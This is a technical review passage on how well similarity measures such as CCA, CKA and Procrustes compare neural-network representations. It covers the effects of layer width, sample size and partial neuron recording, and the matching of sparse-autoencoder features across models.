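An influential early test comes from Kornblith and colleagues, who began with a general argument against CCA. It covers every score that stays the same when an invertible matrix mixes a layer's neurons. Take two layers of p neurons recorded on n inputs, with p at least n, and suppose that the n rows of each table are linearly independent. Add p − n rows to each table so that both become square and invertible, and call the results X′ and Y′. The matrix A = X′⁻¹Y′ is then invertible, and XA = Y. A score s that ignores such mixing must therefore satisfy

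$$s(X,Z) = s(XA,Z) = s(Y,Z)$$

for any third representation Z. All layers of that width get the same score, whatever their neurons compute, and a cleverer way of averaging the canonical correlations would not help.

The argument doesn't apply when there are more inputs than neurons. Kornblith and colleagues found it unnatural that computing a similarity score could require more examples than training the network. But the inputs used to compute the score don't need labels, so it is often easy to get enough images or text.

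The researchers trained ten small convolutional networks of identical design on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, from different random starting points. For each layer of one network, they found the layer of another network with the highest similarity score. A match is correct if the two layers are in the same position. They repeated the test on ten Transformer encoders trained to translate English into German. The table gives the percentage of correct matches. For the Transformers, this is a range over four places in each sublayer where one can record activations.

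| Score | Convolutional networks | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean CCA | 1.4 | 85–95 |
| Mean squared CCA | 10.6 | 88–95 |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9 | 76–90 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 87–96 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 74–96 |
| Random guessing | 11.1 | 8.3 |

On the convolutional networks, CKA was almost always right and the CCA-based scores were no better than guessing. The theorem can't explain this. The researchers used the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set, and the widest layer has 16,384 neurons if each channel at each image position counts as one. Their remark that some convolutional layers have more neurons than there are training examples implies they counted this way. With this count, the layer widths give the following noise levels and thresholds for two layers in the same position.

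| Layers | Neurons | c1 = c2 | Mean squared correlation from noise | Threshold ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 16,384 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.70 |
| 3–5 | 8,192 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.44 |
| 6 | 4,096 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.30 |
| 7–8 | 2,304 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 9 (pooling) | 64 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.04 |

In the first two layers, a threshold of 0.70 could hide many shared directions. But mean CCA also failed on the pooling layer, which has nearly 800 inputs per neuron and a threshold of 0.04. If it had always matched the pooling layers correctly, its overall accuracy would have been at least 11% (one in nine). Its actual accuracy was 1.4%, so it matched them correctly at most 13% of the time.

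The more likely cause is that the noise level varies with the layer being tried. For unrelated layers, the mean squared correlation is the wider layer's width divided by n, so a search for the best match favours the widest candidates. Kornblith and colleagues estimate that two networks share about ten dimensions of the pooling layer, one for each class. If those ten are shared perfectly and the other 54 not at all, the correct match has a mean squared correlation of 0.16. An unrelated layer of 16,384 neurons would score 0.33 and be chosen instead. Dilution contributes, since a match on all 64 dimensions would have scored 1 and been chosen.

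PWCCA was right one time in nine, exactly as often as a search that always returned the same wide layer. Mean CCA did far worse, so it must have systematically given the wrong layers higher scores. Those scores may partly reflect real similarity, since the early layers are functions of the same photographs, and a weighted sum of 16,384 neurons may predict some of what a later layer computes. Shuffling the images for one network and recomputing the scores for every pair of layers would show how much of each score is noise.

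The Transformer results fit this explanation. All the Transformer layers have the same width, so width gives no candidate an advantage, and the CCA-based scores do about as well as CKA. The comparison with the convolutional test isn't clean, because the Transformer test also used more inputs (75,804 word tokens). With that many inputs, c1 would be only 0.007 at a width of 512, a common choice. Still, the paper's appendix shows that CCA can recognise the same layer in two networks, although the paper's convolutional result is often cited as showing that it can't.

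Kornblith and colleagues also tried a range of variance thresholds for SVCCA on the convolutional networks, and none revealed the layer structure. That would be expected if the wide early layers kept more components than the later ones, since noise would still raise their scores more.

### Comparing scores with what the networks can do

In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021), Ding, Denain and Steinhardt proposed that a similarity score should register differences that affect what a network can do and ignore the rest. They compared PWCCA and CKA with orthogonal Procrustes, an older method that rotates one representation to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance.

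The first test compared five pairs of BERT models that differed only in their random seed. BERT is a language model with 12 layers of 768 neurons. By PWCCA, layer 7 of one copy was further from layer 7 of the other than from any other layer of its own network. CKA did better, placing the two seventh layers closer to each other than layer 7 was to layer 4 or layer 10 of the same network.

Unequal widths can't explain this result. Ding and colleagues suggest that low-variance directions differ between seeds but carry over from layer to layer within a single network, and that CCA gives them too much weight. If so, PWCCA's result is defensible as a measure of what can be read out linearly from both layers, since layers 7 and 8 of one network may really share more such quantities than two seventh layers from different seeds do. The result is wrong only by the standard that a change of seed shouldn't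 matter.

The second test removed principal components from a layer, starting with the smallest, and compared the result with the original layer. Ding and colleagues counted the change as detectable once the layer's distance from the original exceeded the typical distance between two networks trained from different seeds. They also trained a linear probe to classify the sentiment of film reviews from the remaining components. With the last layer intact, the probe was 80% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

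| Score | Components removed before the damage is detectable | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 55% | 75% |
| Procrustes | 85% | 70% |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |

CKA therefore fails to detect the removal of all but about 23 of the 768 components, even though this removal eliminates more than half of the probe's advantage over guessing. Removing the 55% of components with the lowest variance lowered the probe's accuracy by five percentage points, so in this layer they hold some information about sentiment that the larger ones don't replace, and aren't just noise. The test doesn't show whether the network itself uses that information.

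PWCCA's better result is little evidence of how it handles faint shared features. Every direction that survives the deletion is identical in the two representations, so its correlation is exactly 1 and sampling noise doesn't affect it. With the plain mean, removing k of 768 components gives a distance of k/768, whichever components they are, if the missing directions count as zeros, as they do in Ding and colleagues' formula.

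Ding and colleagues then expanded both tests into a larger benchmark. In each group of representations, they used the one that performed best on a task as the reference. For each of the others, they measured how much worse it performed than the reference and its distance from the reference under each similarity score. They then computed the rank correlation between the performance gaps and the distances. The table shows the results for language models. The mean CCA column comes from the appendix, averaged over layers where necessary.

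| What varied | Task | PWCCA | Mean CCA | CKA | Procrustes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed and layer | Question answering (probe) | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Seed and layer | Sentiment (probe) | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Seed and components removed | Sentiment (probe) | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Fine-tuning seed | Sentences with misleading word overlap | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
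| Both training seeds | Antonyms | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| Both training seeds | Numbers | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The mean-CCA figures may contain a sign error, because the appendix gives a p-value of 1 for correlations of about 0.85 in the first two rows. Taken at face value, the figures don't support the paper's statement that PWCCA performs far better than the plain mean, except when components are removed.

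The fourth row complicates the result of the first test. It compares 100 copies of BERT that started from the same pretrained model and differed only in the seed used for fine-tuning (further training on a specific task). The copies performed about equally well on ordinary sentences, but their accuracy on the misleading ones ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The CCA-based scores tracked these differences better than CKA, especially in the last layer, where PWCCA's rank correlation was 0.57 and CKA's was 0.19. So some of CCA's sensitivity to the seed reflects real differences in behaviour.

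The benchmark has 30,480 examples, each comparing a representation with a reference. Of these, 26,740 involve image classifiers, and PWCCA has no results for them because some layers had more neurons than there were images. The evidence on CCA therefore comes from the other 3,740 examples, all from BERT models. On the image classifiers, neither CKA nor Procrustes could predict which networks would cope best with corrupted photographs, with average rank correlations of about 0.06.

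### Networks that solve a task the same way

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used a different kind of ground truth. A recurrent network reads its input one step at a time and updates an internal state, so researchers can study how the state changes over time as well as what it contains. The team trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks, with four architectures, two activation functions (the nonlinear function that each neuron applies), layers of 64 to 256 neurons and 30 random seeds per configuration.

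In the first task, a network receives three streams of pulses and must remember the last pulse, +1 or −1, in each. A typical network settles into one of eight stable states, one for each combination of remembered values. Unstable points between these states direct the network from one to another. Maheswaranathan and colleagues turned this layout into a graph by nudging the network away from each point 100 times and recording where it ended up. The graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions, but SVCCA, keeping about 95% of the variance, separated the networks by architecture and activation function. CKA grouped them similarly.

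The task guarantees that the trained networks share three features as defined here, namely the three remembered values. A common layout of stable states wouldn't guarantee this by itself, since it needn't correspond to anything one can read out linearly. Each network's outputs are weighted sums of its state, and all the trained networks make few errors, so the three values can be read out almost perfectly from each network. For any two networks, at least three population canonical correlations must therefore be close to 1. The networks' activity roughly traces the corners of a cube, one for each combination of values, so these features also have high variance and SVCCA's cut should keep them. The differences that SVCCA found must come mostly from the other directions included in its average.

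In the third task, a network receives two noisy signals and a cue, and must output the running total of the cued signal. The mean canonical correlation between a trained and an untrained network was sometimes higher than between two trained networks with different activation functions. Both trained networks contain the running total, which the untrained one never learned to compute, so anyone who used the mean to decide which pair shared the solution would choose the wrong pair in those cases. An untrained network still responds to the same inputs, which is enough to produce many moderate correlations.

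Sampling noise probably isn't the main problem here, because the layers are small and SVCCA reduces them further. The evidence for common dynamics is also limited, because comparing the graphs requires the same number of fixed points in each network, and the researchers discarded the networks that differed, which were less than a tenth of the total. In the third task, the layout of fixed points also varied with the activation function.

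### What later benchmarks changed

The largest benchmark since then is *ReSi* (Klabunde, Wald and colleagues, 2024), which applies 24 similarity measures to 14 architectures and seven datasets of graphs, text and images. Two of its six tests follow Ding and colleagues in comparing scores with differences in accuracy or predictions. Three use groups of networks trained in different ways and check whether networks in the same group get higher scores than networks in different groups. The last checks whether neighbouring layers of a single network get higher scores than distant ones.

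The most relevant test adds artificial marks, called shortcuts, to the training data. For some groups of networks the marks always match the correct label, and for others they match it only some of the time or are random, so the networks learn to rely on them to different degrees. Another test trains some groups on correct labels and others on partly or wholly random ones. The table gives results for one architecture of each kind, where 1 means the score separates the groups perfectly.

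| Score | Shortcuts: graphs | Shortcuts: text | Shortcuts: images | Random labels: graphs | Random labels: text | Random labels: images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.81 |
| SVCCA | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| CKA | 1.00 | 0.38 | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.59 | 1.00 |

PWCCA and SVCCA summarize the same kind of correlations, but on the shortcut tests each does well where the other does badly. In the image classifiers, the shortcut may lie in low-variance directions that SVCCA removes, but the benchmark doesn't test this.

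PWCCA's poor results on text are probably due in part to having too few inputs. The test compared BERT layers of 768 neurons using the 872 sentences in the validation set of a sentiment dataset. If PWCCA used all the dimensions, at least 664 of its 768 correlations had to equal 1 in every comparison. Even two tables of random numbers of the same size would have had a mean correlation of at least 0.86. The remaining correlations hold some information, because PWCCA ordered the layers within a BERT model perfectly. But the comparison with CKA on text is hardly a fair test of CCA with adequate data.

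Across all the tests, Klabunde and colleagues found that CCA-based measures generally did worse than most other families of measures, and that there was no overall winner. CKA came first on text, eighth on images and eleventh on graphs, so its near-perfect result in the layer-matching test doesn't carry over to every comparison. Procrustes, which had done well in Ding and colleagues' tests, stayed in the top half. *From Layers to Networks* (2026) reuses ReSi to test new measures and still describes the performance of such measures as "very task-dependent".

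Some of the best results on images and graphs came from measures based only on whether the same inputs are close neighbours in both representations. Gröger and colleagues give a reason to expect such measures to be less sensitive to width. If each of n inputs has k nearest neighbours, unrelated representations share a fraction k/(n − 1) of those neighbours on average, regardless of the number of neurons. With ten neighbours and 1,024 inputs, that is about 1%. In their comparison of vision and language models, the trend in neighbour agreement remained after correction for noise, while the trend in CKA mostly disappeared. These measures avoid the bias towards wide layers, but they don't identify which features the networks share.

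Another result raises doubts about using performance as the ground truth. Umar and Laio (2026), in *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks*, analysed pairs of two-layer linear networks, with each network trained on its own noisy examples of the same rule. They show that networks that perform better on new data don't necessarily have more similar representations. A score could therefore measure similarity correctly and still do badly on a benchmark that ranks pairs by differences in accuracy.

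### Planting a shared feature

These tests on trained networks check whether a score ranks pairs of representations correctly. A score can rank every pair correctly and still miss a particular shared feature in all of them, for instance if it responds only to the largest components. It can also fail the test, as CCA did on the convolutional networks, even if the individual correlations would have revealed the shared directions. None of the tests plants a single shared feature with a known correlation and varies the number of probe inputs.

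Two recent studies come close to such a test. Gröger and colleagues added a common signal of varying strength to pairs of random tables, with 128 to 4,096 inputs and 128 to 2,048 neurons. Their measures included CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA. After they corrected the scores by shuffling, the false alarm rate stayed at or below the intended 5%, and the detection rate rose rapidly as the signal got stronger. But the tables were artificial, and the study tested summary scores rather than the top canonical correlation, so it doesn't check the recovery threshold.

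Umar and Laio have trained networks and a known correlation, but vary the number of training examples instead. Let α be the number of training examples divided by the number of input dimensions, and S the ratio of signal variance to noise variance in the rule the networks learn. Under simplifying assumptions about the inputs and the weights, the correlation between what the two networks learn is

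$$\rho = \frac{S}{S + \frac{1}{\alpha-1}} \;\;(\alpha>1), \qquad \rho = \frac{\alpha S}{S + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}} \;\;(\alpha<1).$$

For S = 1, the correlation is 0.17 at α = 0.5, falls to zero at α = 1, then rises to 0.5 at α = 2 and 0.91 at α = 11. In simulations with 200 input dimensions and 100 hidden neurons, the paper's neighbour-based similarity measure followed the theory when evaluated on 10,000 test inputs. The simulations did not use CCA.

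To test the threshold directly, a researcher could record real activations from two 768-neuron layers, shuffle the inputs of one so that the layers become unrelated, and then add a signal to each layer, with a known correlation between the two signals. The shuffled activations would keep their uneven variances and heavy tails, which the Gaussian theory leaves out. If the best readouts of the two signals correlate at 0.5, the theory predicts an outlier only with more than 3,840 inputs.

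The theorems assume that the two networks share only a few directions and are otherwise uncorrelated. Without the shuffle, two networks trained on the same data may have hundreds of moderate correlations besides the planted feature, and the threshold for detecting that feature could be quite different.

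## When only some of the neurons are recorded

The tests on trained networks mostly used every neuron in a layer. When neuroscientists compare a brain with an artificial network, their electrodes record only a small fraction of the neurons in a brain region. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (Kang, Canatar and Chung, 2025) uses random matrix theory to work out how this affects CCA and CKA. Recording too few neurons lowers the similarity score, unlike using too few inputs, which raises the sample correlations.

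In the earlier two-neuron example, both networks contain the quantity s, but reading it out requires both of a network's neurons. If a researcher records only the first neuron of each network, the canonical correlation falls from 1 to 0.1. Testing more inputs wouldn't raise it, because 0.1 is the population correlation between those two neurons.

### The setup

Kang and colleagues consider a large population of neurons and a fixed set of n inputs. The researcher sees only p measurements, each a sum of all the neurons' activations with random Gaussian weights. They use this random projection to approximate recording p neurons chosen at random. They aim to estimate the score that the whole populations would get on the same n inputs. Any chance agreement caused by a small n is therefore part of the score they want to estimate, and the only error comes from the missing neurons.

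Plain CCA would be useless as a target because every correlation equals 1 once a population has at least n neurons. In their experiments, Kang and colleagues use "CCA" to mean SVCCA with the top ten components of each representation.

Both scores can be written in terms of overlaps between principal components. A component takes one value on each input, and these n values, scaled to unit length, form a vector. Let M_ij be the squared inner product between the vector of the first representation's i-th component and that of the second's j-th. If λ_i and μ_j are the variances of these components, then

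$$\text{SVCCA} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} M_{ij}, \qquad \text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j M_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2\,\sum_j\mu_j^2}}.$$

### How the components spread out

With few neurons, the components computed from the recording are mixtures of the true ones. Suppose two true components have variances λ̃_i and λ̃_j. The random weights create a chance covariance between them, typically about √(λ̃_iλ̃_j/p), and the components mix in proportion to this covariance divided by the gap between their variances. When the mixing is small, the fraction of the i-th sample component that comes from the j-th true one is about

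$$\frac{\tilde\lambda_i\tilde\lambda_j}{p\,(\tilde\lambda_i-\tilde\lambda_j)^2}.$$

In one of Kang and colleagues' examples, the k-th variance is proportional to 1/k^1.2. With 30 neurons, the first component gets about 5% of its squared length from the second. For the fifth and sixth, the formula gives 69%, which is far too large for a small-mixing approximation to be accurate and indicates that the two are thoroughly mixed. The small components have variances so close together that even a slight chance covariance mixes them. Physicists call this delocalization. For a single strong component against a flat background, delocalization sets in abruptly, at a threshold like the one for PCA described earlier.

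When n and p are both large, the average measured overlaps are

$$M = Q_X\,\tilde M\,Q_Y^{\top}.$$

Here M̃ contains the true overlaps between the two populations. Entry (i, j) of Q_X is the average squared overlap between the i-th sample component and the j-th true component of the first population, and Q_Y is defined the same way for the second. If the researcher records every neuron of the second network, Q_Y is the identity matrix and drops out.

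The entries of Q have an explicit formula, which Kang and colleagues take from earlier work in random matrix theory. With φ = n/p,

$$Q_{ij} = \frac{1}{n}\cdot\frac{\varphi\lambda_i\tilde\lambda_j}{\left[\tilde\lambda_j(1-\varphi)-\lambda_i+\varphi\lambda_i\tilde\lambda_j h(\lambda_i)\right]^2+\left[\pi\varphi\lambda_i\tilde\lambda_j f(\lambda_i)\right]^2}.$$

In this formula, λ_i is the variance of the i-th sample component, and λ̃_j is the variance of the j-th true component. The function f(λ_i) is the density of sample variances near λ_i, and h(λ_i) is the average of 1/(λ_i − λ) over the other sample variances λ. The first squared term is zero for the true variance that best matches λ_i. The second determines how widely the sample component spreads around that match, and it is larger where the sample variances are densely packed.

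### What happens to a shared feature

The same theory tells us how well the recorded neurons can reproduce a feature that lies along one true component. On the n inputs, their best readout captures a fraction

$$\frac{\tilde\lambda_j}{\tilde\lambda_j+\kappa}$$

of the component's variance. The constant κ makes the fractions add up to p, since p neurons span p dimensions. If a second network, recorded in full, contains the component exactly, this fraction is the squared correlation between its readout and the best readout from the recorded neurons. The table gives the fractions for 200 inputs and variances proportional to 1/k^1.2.

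| True component | 30 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 5th | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| 20th | 0.37 | 0.84 |
| 50th | 0.16 | 0.64 |
| Unrelated direction (p/n) | 0.15 | 0.50 |

With 30 neurons, the 50th component gives almost the same squared correlation as a direction unrelated to the network, although the full networks share the component perfectly. Recording 100 neurons makes the component easier to reproduce but also raises the squared correlation that chance alone produces. A researcher with few neurons and few inputs has both problems, and they don't usefully offset each other.

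### Tests on activations and recordings

Kang and colleagues checked the formula on a pretrained ResNet18, an image classifier, with CIFAR-10 photographs as inputs. They projected a layer's activations onto varying numbers of random directions, and the overlaps between the leading components of the projected activations and those of the full layer matched the theory. With few projections, the CKA between the full layer and its projected activations was misleadingly low.

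They then built synthetic pairs of populations with identical structure, for which SVCCA and CKA should both be 1. Both measured scores fell as the number of neurons fell, again as predicted.

Recording only some of the neurons can also rank models in the wrong order. Kang and colleagues constructed a synthetic "brain" and two models. The first model overlapped mainly with the brain's top three components and the second with the next three. The second model had the higher true SVCCA score, but with 200 stimuli and 30 neurons, the first scored higher. By the fractions above, 30 neurons capture on average 90% of the variance of the top three components but only 76% for the next three. The second model's true score would therefore have to be about 19% higher than the first's for it to still rank first. In practice the gap would have to be larger, because keeping only ten components loses part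 of what the neurons capture.

The same thing could happen when researchers rank artificial networks by their resemblance to a brain area. Kang and colleagues compared 32 vision models with recordings from V2, an early visual area of the primate cortex, after cutting the data from 103 neurons to 20. Their corrected scores were consistently higher than the raw ones, and some models with low raw scores ranked above others after the correction. The published plots compare the corrected scores only with the raw scores from 20 neurons. Checking whether the corrected scores came close to the scores from all 103 would have been a better test.

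### Correcting for the missing neurons

The correction runs the theory backwards, with the second network recorded in full:

1. Assume that the true variances follow a power law, with the k-th proportional to 1/k^(1+δ), and find the δ that best explains the sample variances.
2. Compute Q from these variances, n and p. The directions of the true components aren't needed, because random projection mixes them in the same way on average wherever they point.
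3. Search for true overlaps M̃, all between 0 and 1, that bring QM̃ as close as possible to the measured M.

The estimated overlaps and variances then go into the formulas for SVCCA and CKA. On the identical synthetic populations, the corrected scores were close to 1 even with about 20 neurons.

Twenty neurons give at most 20 nonzero variances, so the power law assumed in the first step has to supply the rest. Kang and colleagues chose a power law because earlier recordings from visual cortex roughly follow one, but they suggest that a power law with a break in it might fit some data better. If the true variances fall off differently, Q and the correction will both be wrong.

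The third step can recover only the leading components. Suppose there are two components, and the rows of Q are (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). If a direction in the second network matches the first true component, its measured overlaps are 0.9 and 0.1. If it matches the second, they are 0.1 and 0.9, so we can tell which component it matches. But if both rows are (0.5, 0.5), the measured overlaps are 0.5 and 0.5 in either case, and no calculation can tell the two cases apart. The rows for small components look like this unless there are far more neurons than inputs. Measured overlaps also vary from one sample of neurons to another, even when the samples are very large, so Kang and colleagues recommend averaging over repeated samples.

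They argue that the leading components are enough because these dominate both CKA and SVCCA. They are enough for the scores, but a shared feature outside the leading components barely affected the score before the correction, and the correction doesn't change that.

### Correcting CKA without a power law

For CKA, missing neurons affect only the denominator on average. Kang and colleagues point out that the expected numerator is the same for a sample as for the whole population, because the changes in the variances offset the changes in the components. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, turned this into a simple formula. If researchers record p neurons from one population and q from the other, the expected CKA is roughly the true value multiplied by

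$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{\gamma_X-1}{p}\right)\left(1+\frac{\gamma_Y-1}{q}\right)}}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\left(\sum_i\tilde\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\tilde\lambda_i^2}.$$

The effective dimension γ is 1 if one component has all the variance, and equals the number of components if they all have equal variance. For two identical populations with 300 components of equal variance and 200 recorded neurons each, the formula gives a CKA of 0.40 instead of 1.

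This factor applies to the version of CKA that already corrects for a limited number of inputs, which is now standard. Without that correction, using few inputs raises the score. For two unrelated tables of random numbers with 512 neurons each, Chun and colleagues quote a formula that gives a CKA of 0.20 with 2,000 inputs and 0.72 with 200. The standard correction brings both to about zero. Missing neurons lower the corrected score only when the populations really are similar, because multiplying zero by the factor above still gives zero. The near-zero scores are therefore not evidence that the correction also solves the problem of missing neurons, although an earlier paper took them as such.

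Chun and colleagues' own estimator also leaves out the terms that compare a neuron with itself, and it needs no assumption about how the variances fall off. They tested it on recordings from about 1,000 electrodes in each of two monkeys, across visual areas V1, V4 and IT. They split the electrodes in one area of one animal into two random groups, so the true CKA was 1. The standard estimates were far too low and depended heavily on the number of electrodes, while the new ones stayed close to 1. This is stronger evidence than the V2 comparison because the true CKA was known.

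The corrected CKA between the two monkeys was about 0.6 for V1, 0.45 for V4 and 0.3 for IT. Artificial networks also resemble IT less than V1, but relative to how similar the two monkeys are, the networks matched all three areas about equally well, so their lower similarity to IT is not necessarily a failing of the networks.

Even this estimator has some bias left. Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026) prove in *Centered Kernel Distance* that no unbiased estimator of CKA exists. They study a related distance that omits CKA's normalization, and its square does have an unbiased estimator. With n inputs and with p and q neurons from the two systems, the variance of that estimator shrinks at least as fast as 1/n + 1/p + 1/q, however complex the inputs are. This sum is 0.03 with 100 inputs and 100 neurons from each system. Ten times as many inputs would lower it only to 0.021, so Xiong and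 colleagues advise keeping the numbers of inputs and neurons roughly equal. In a comparison of four trained networks and six sets of monkey recordings, balanced samples ranked the similarities about as well as, or better than, samples with either ten times as many inputs or ten times as many neurons.

The same advice would make plain CCA useless for finding a shared direction, because every correlation would equal 1.

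### Leaving out neurons to save computation

Researchers can read every neuron of an artificial network, but wide layers take a lot of memory, so some sample or project them. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) randomly projected layers with more than 4,096 dimensions down to that number to choose the layer that best matched human judgements, then used the full chosen layer for the reported similarity scores. For CKA, the projection would probably have done little harm anyway. If a layer has an effective dimension of 100, Chun and colleagues' formula gives a loss of about 1%.

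Many trained layers are so redundant that many more neurons can be removed without changing the representation much. In *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023) compared random subsets of the 2,048 neurons in the last hidden layer of ResNet50, a larger relative of ResNet18. Two subsets that each contained 20% of the neurons had a CKA of about 0.8 with each other. In a version trained to resist deliberately misleading images, subsets of 10% were enough to reach that score.

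A subset of neurons can have a high CKA with the full layer and still lack the feature that a researcher wants to compare. Nanda and colleagues also trained linear probes on subsets of the standard ResNet50's neurons. To reach 90% of the full layer's accuracy, the probes needed only 10% of the neurons on CIFAR-10 but 80% for telling flower species apart. The CKA between a subset and the full layer hardly differed between these datasets. The accuracy lost by dropping neurons was also concentrated in a few classes.

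Deliberately dropping neurons lowers CCA's recovery threshold, but whether this helps CCA find a shared feature depends on how redundant the neurons are. Take two 512-neuron layers and 2,000 inputs, and suppose the neurons are uncorrelated and a shared feature is spread evenly over them. Keeping a random half of each layer lowers the threshold from 0.59 to 0.38. But it also halves the feature's canonical correlation, so CCA finds the feature only if its correlation in the full layers is above 0.77. If instead the layers are so redundant that 102 neurons from each can reproduce 90% of the variance of the feature's readouts, keeping only those neurons lowers the required correlation to 0.26.

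How researchers choose the neurons also matters. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) notes that the error in CKA shrinks as the sample grows if sampling is uniform, while biased sampling converges to a different score. An electrode array can give a biased sample because it records neighbouring neurons, which in many brain areas have similar functions. Keeping only a network's most active neurons would also bias the sample, and a correction that assumes random sampling wouldn't remove this kind of bias.

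Random subsets and random projections aren't interchangeable either. Nanda and colleagues found that probes trained on a random subset of neurons did significantly better than probes trained on the same number of random projections. Kang and colleagues' theory and ResNet18 test both concern projections, so their formula may not be accurate for a subset of actual neurons.

### Low similarity that more neurons would not raise

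Two networks can also score low because they actually learned different things from noisy data. Umar and Laio, whose May 2026 analysis of linear networks came up earlier, also studied this in image classifiers. They trained pairs of identical networks from the same starting weights on separate parts of CIFAR-10, with some of the labels replaced by random ones. The last hidden layers became less similar as the share of random labels grew. Similarity also dipped at an intermediate number of training images, close to the point where the networks could barely fit their training data. Recording more neurons or adding probe inputs wouldn't change either result, because "sample size" in this study means the number of training examples.

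Umar and Laio didn't use CCA, SVCCA or CKA, which they consider unsuitable for strongly curved representations. Their measure, Conditional Copula Entropy, finds each input's nearest neighbour in one representation and looks up how near that neighbour is in the other, as a rank. If the ranks are spread evenly, the measure is zero, and the more they cluster at particular values, the higher it gets. For two one-dimensional Gaussian representations with correlation ρ, it equals

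$$-\tfrac12\ln(1-\rho^2)-\tfrac12\rho^2,$$

which is close to ρ⁴/4 when ρ is small. A correlation of 0.9 gives 0.43, but a correlation of 0.5 gives only 0.02. A value near zero on this measure can therefore come from two networks that share a feature moderately well.

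## Comparing features one at a time

A layer-wide score can be low even when two networks share a feature, so several groups match individual features instead. They first have to find the features, which rarely correspond to single neurons. In superposition, a layer holds more features than it has neurons by storing them along overlapping directions. Each neuron then responds to several unrelated features, and a readout of one feature includes interference from the others.

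### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. It converts an activation vector x into a much longer list of numbers h, most of them zero, and then rebuilds x from that list:

$$h = \mathrm{ReLU}(Wx + b), \qquad \hat{x} = \sum_j h_j d_j.$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training reduces the gap between x and its reconstruction while keeping most entries of h at zero, either by penalising the total size of the entries or by setting all but the k largest to zero. Each entry of h, called a latent, has its own direction d_j in activation space and often responds to something recognisable, such as a particular word. A latent may correspond to a feature, but one feature can be spread over several latents.

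To match latents between two language models, researchers run the same text through both and, for each latent in one model, find the latent in the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly. This search adds far less chance correlation than CCA does, because it chooses from a finite list of latents and doesn't fit weights. Over a million tokens (words or pieces of words), the best of 590,000 unrelated candidates would typically have a correlation of about 0.005. Chance correlations can be much higher for latents that almost never fire. For example, two latents that each fire once, on the same token, correlate perfectly.

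### What matching finds

Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) compared Transformers and Mamba in *Towards Universality*, as mentioned in the first section. They trained SAEs with 24,576 latents on every layer of Mamba and of Pythia, a Transformer, and then matched the latents over a million tokens.

| Comparison | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Two SAEs trained on the same Pythia model | 0.81 |
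| Two Pythia models with different seeds | 0.76 |
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.74 |
| Individual neurons in Pythia and Mamba | near 0 |

Two SAEs trained on the same model fall 0.19 short of a perfect match. Using a different model seed adds 0.05 to that shortfall, and changing the architecture adds only another 0.02. So most of the shortfall between Pythia and Mamba probably comes from the SAEs. The last row doesn't show that CCA would miss the shared features, because CCA can combine neurons.

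More than 30% of Pythia's latents had a match with a correlation above 0.95, but these were mostly simple latents that respond to a single token, such as a suffix or a punctuation mark. Interpretability researchers care least about these features. Latents for more complex patterns typically had best correlations between 0.3 and 0.8, so the evidence that they are shared is weaker.

A latent without a match may still correspond to a feature that both models have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs with 131,000 latents on one layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the SAE's seed. The SAEs shared 30% of their latents. The other 70% had no match even though the SAEs were trained on the same network, and in a comparison of two networks they would have looked specific to one. Larger SAEs seem to share a smaller fraction of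 their latents. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), 91.8% of latents had a match across seeds in an SAE with 512 latents, compared with 54.5% in one with 32,768.

One cause is that an SAE may split a feature that another SAE keeps whole. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) analyse the case where the parts never fire together. If a feature splits into r equal parts, the whole latent has a similarity of only 1/√r with each part, which is 0.71 for two parts and 0.5 for four. Their method corrects for this by letting one latent match several others at once. They also prove that two latents can point in the same direction and never fire together, or point in perpendicular directions and always fire together, so comparing directions can give a different answer from comparing activations.

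Rare features are the hardest to match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found that latents which fail to reappear with a new seed mostly fire rarely and individually contribute little to the model's predictions. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses firing frequency as the baseline for judging other predictors of stability. But Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents lie in subspaces that do reappear. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports something similar for continuous quantities such as hue. Different SAEs divide up the range differently, but their latents together describe much the same geometry. This favours CCA, which compares subspaces and doesn't depend on how an SAE divides them.

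### Ways around the matching problem

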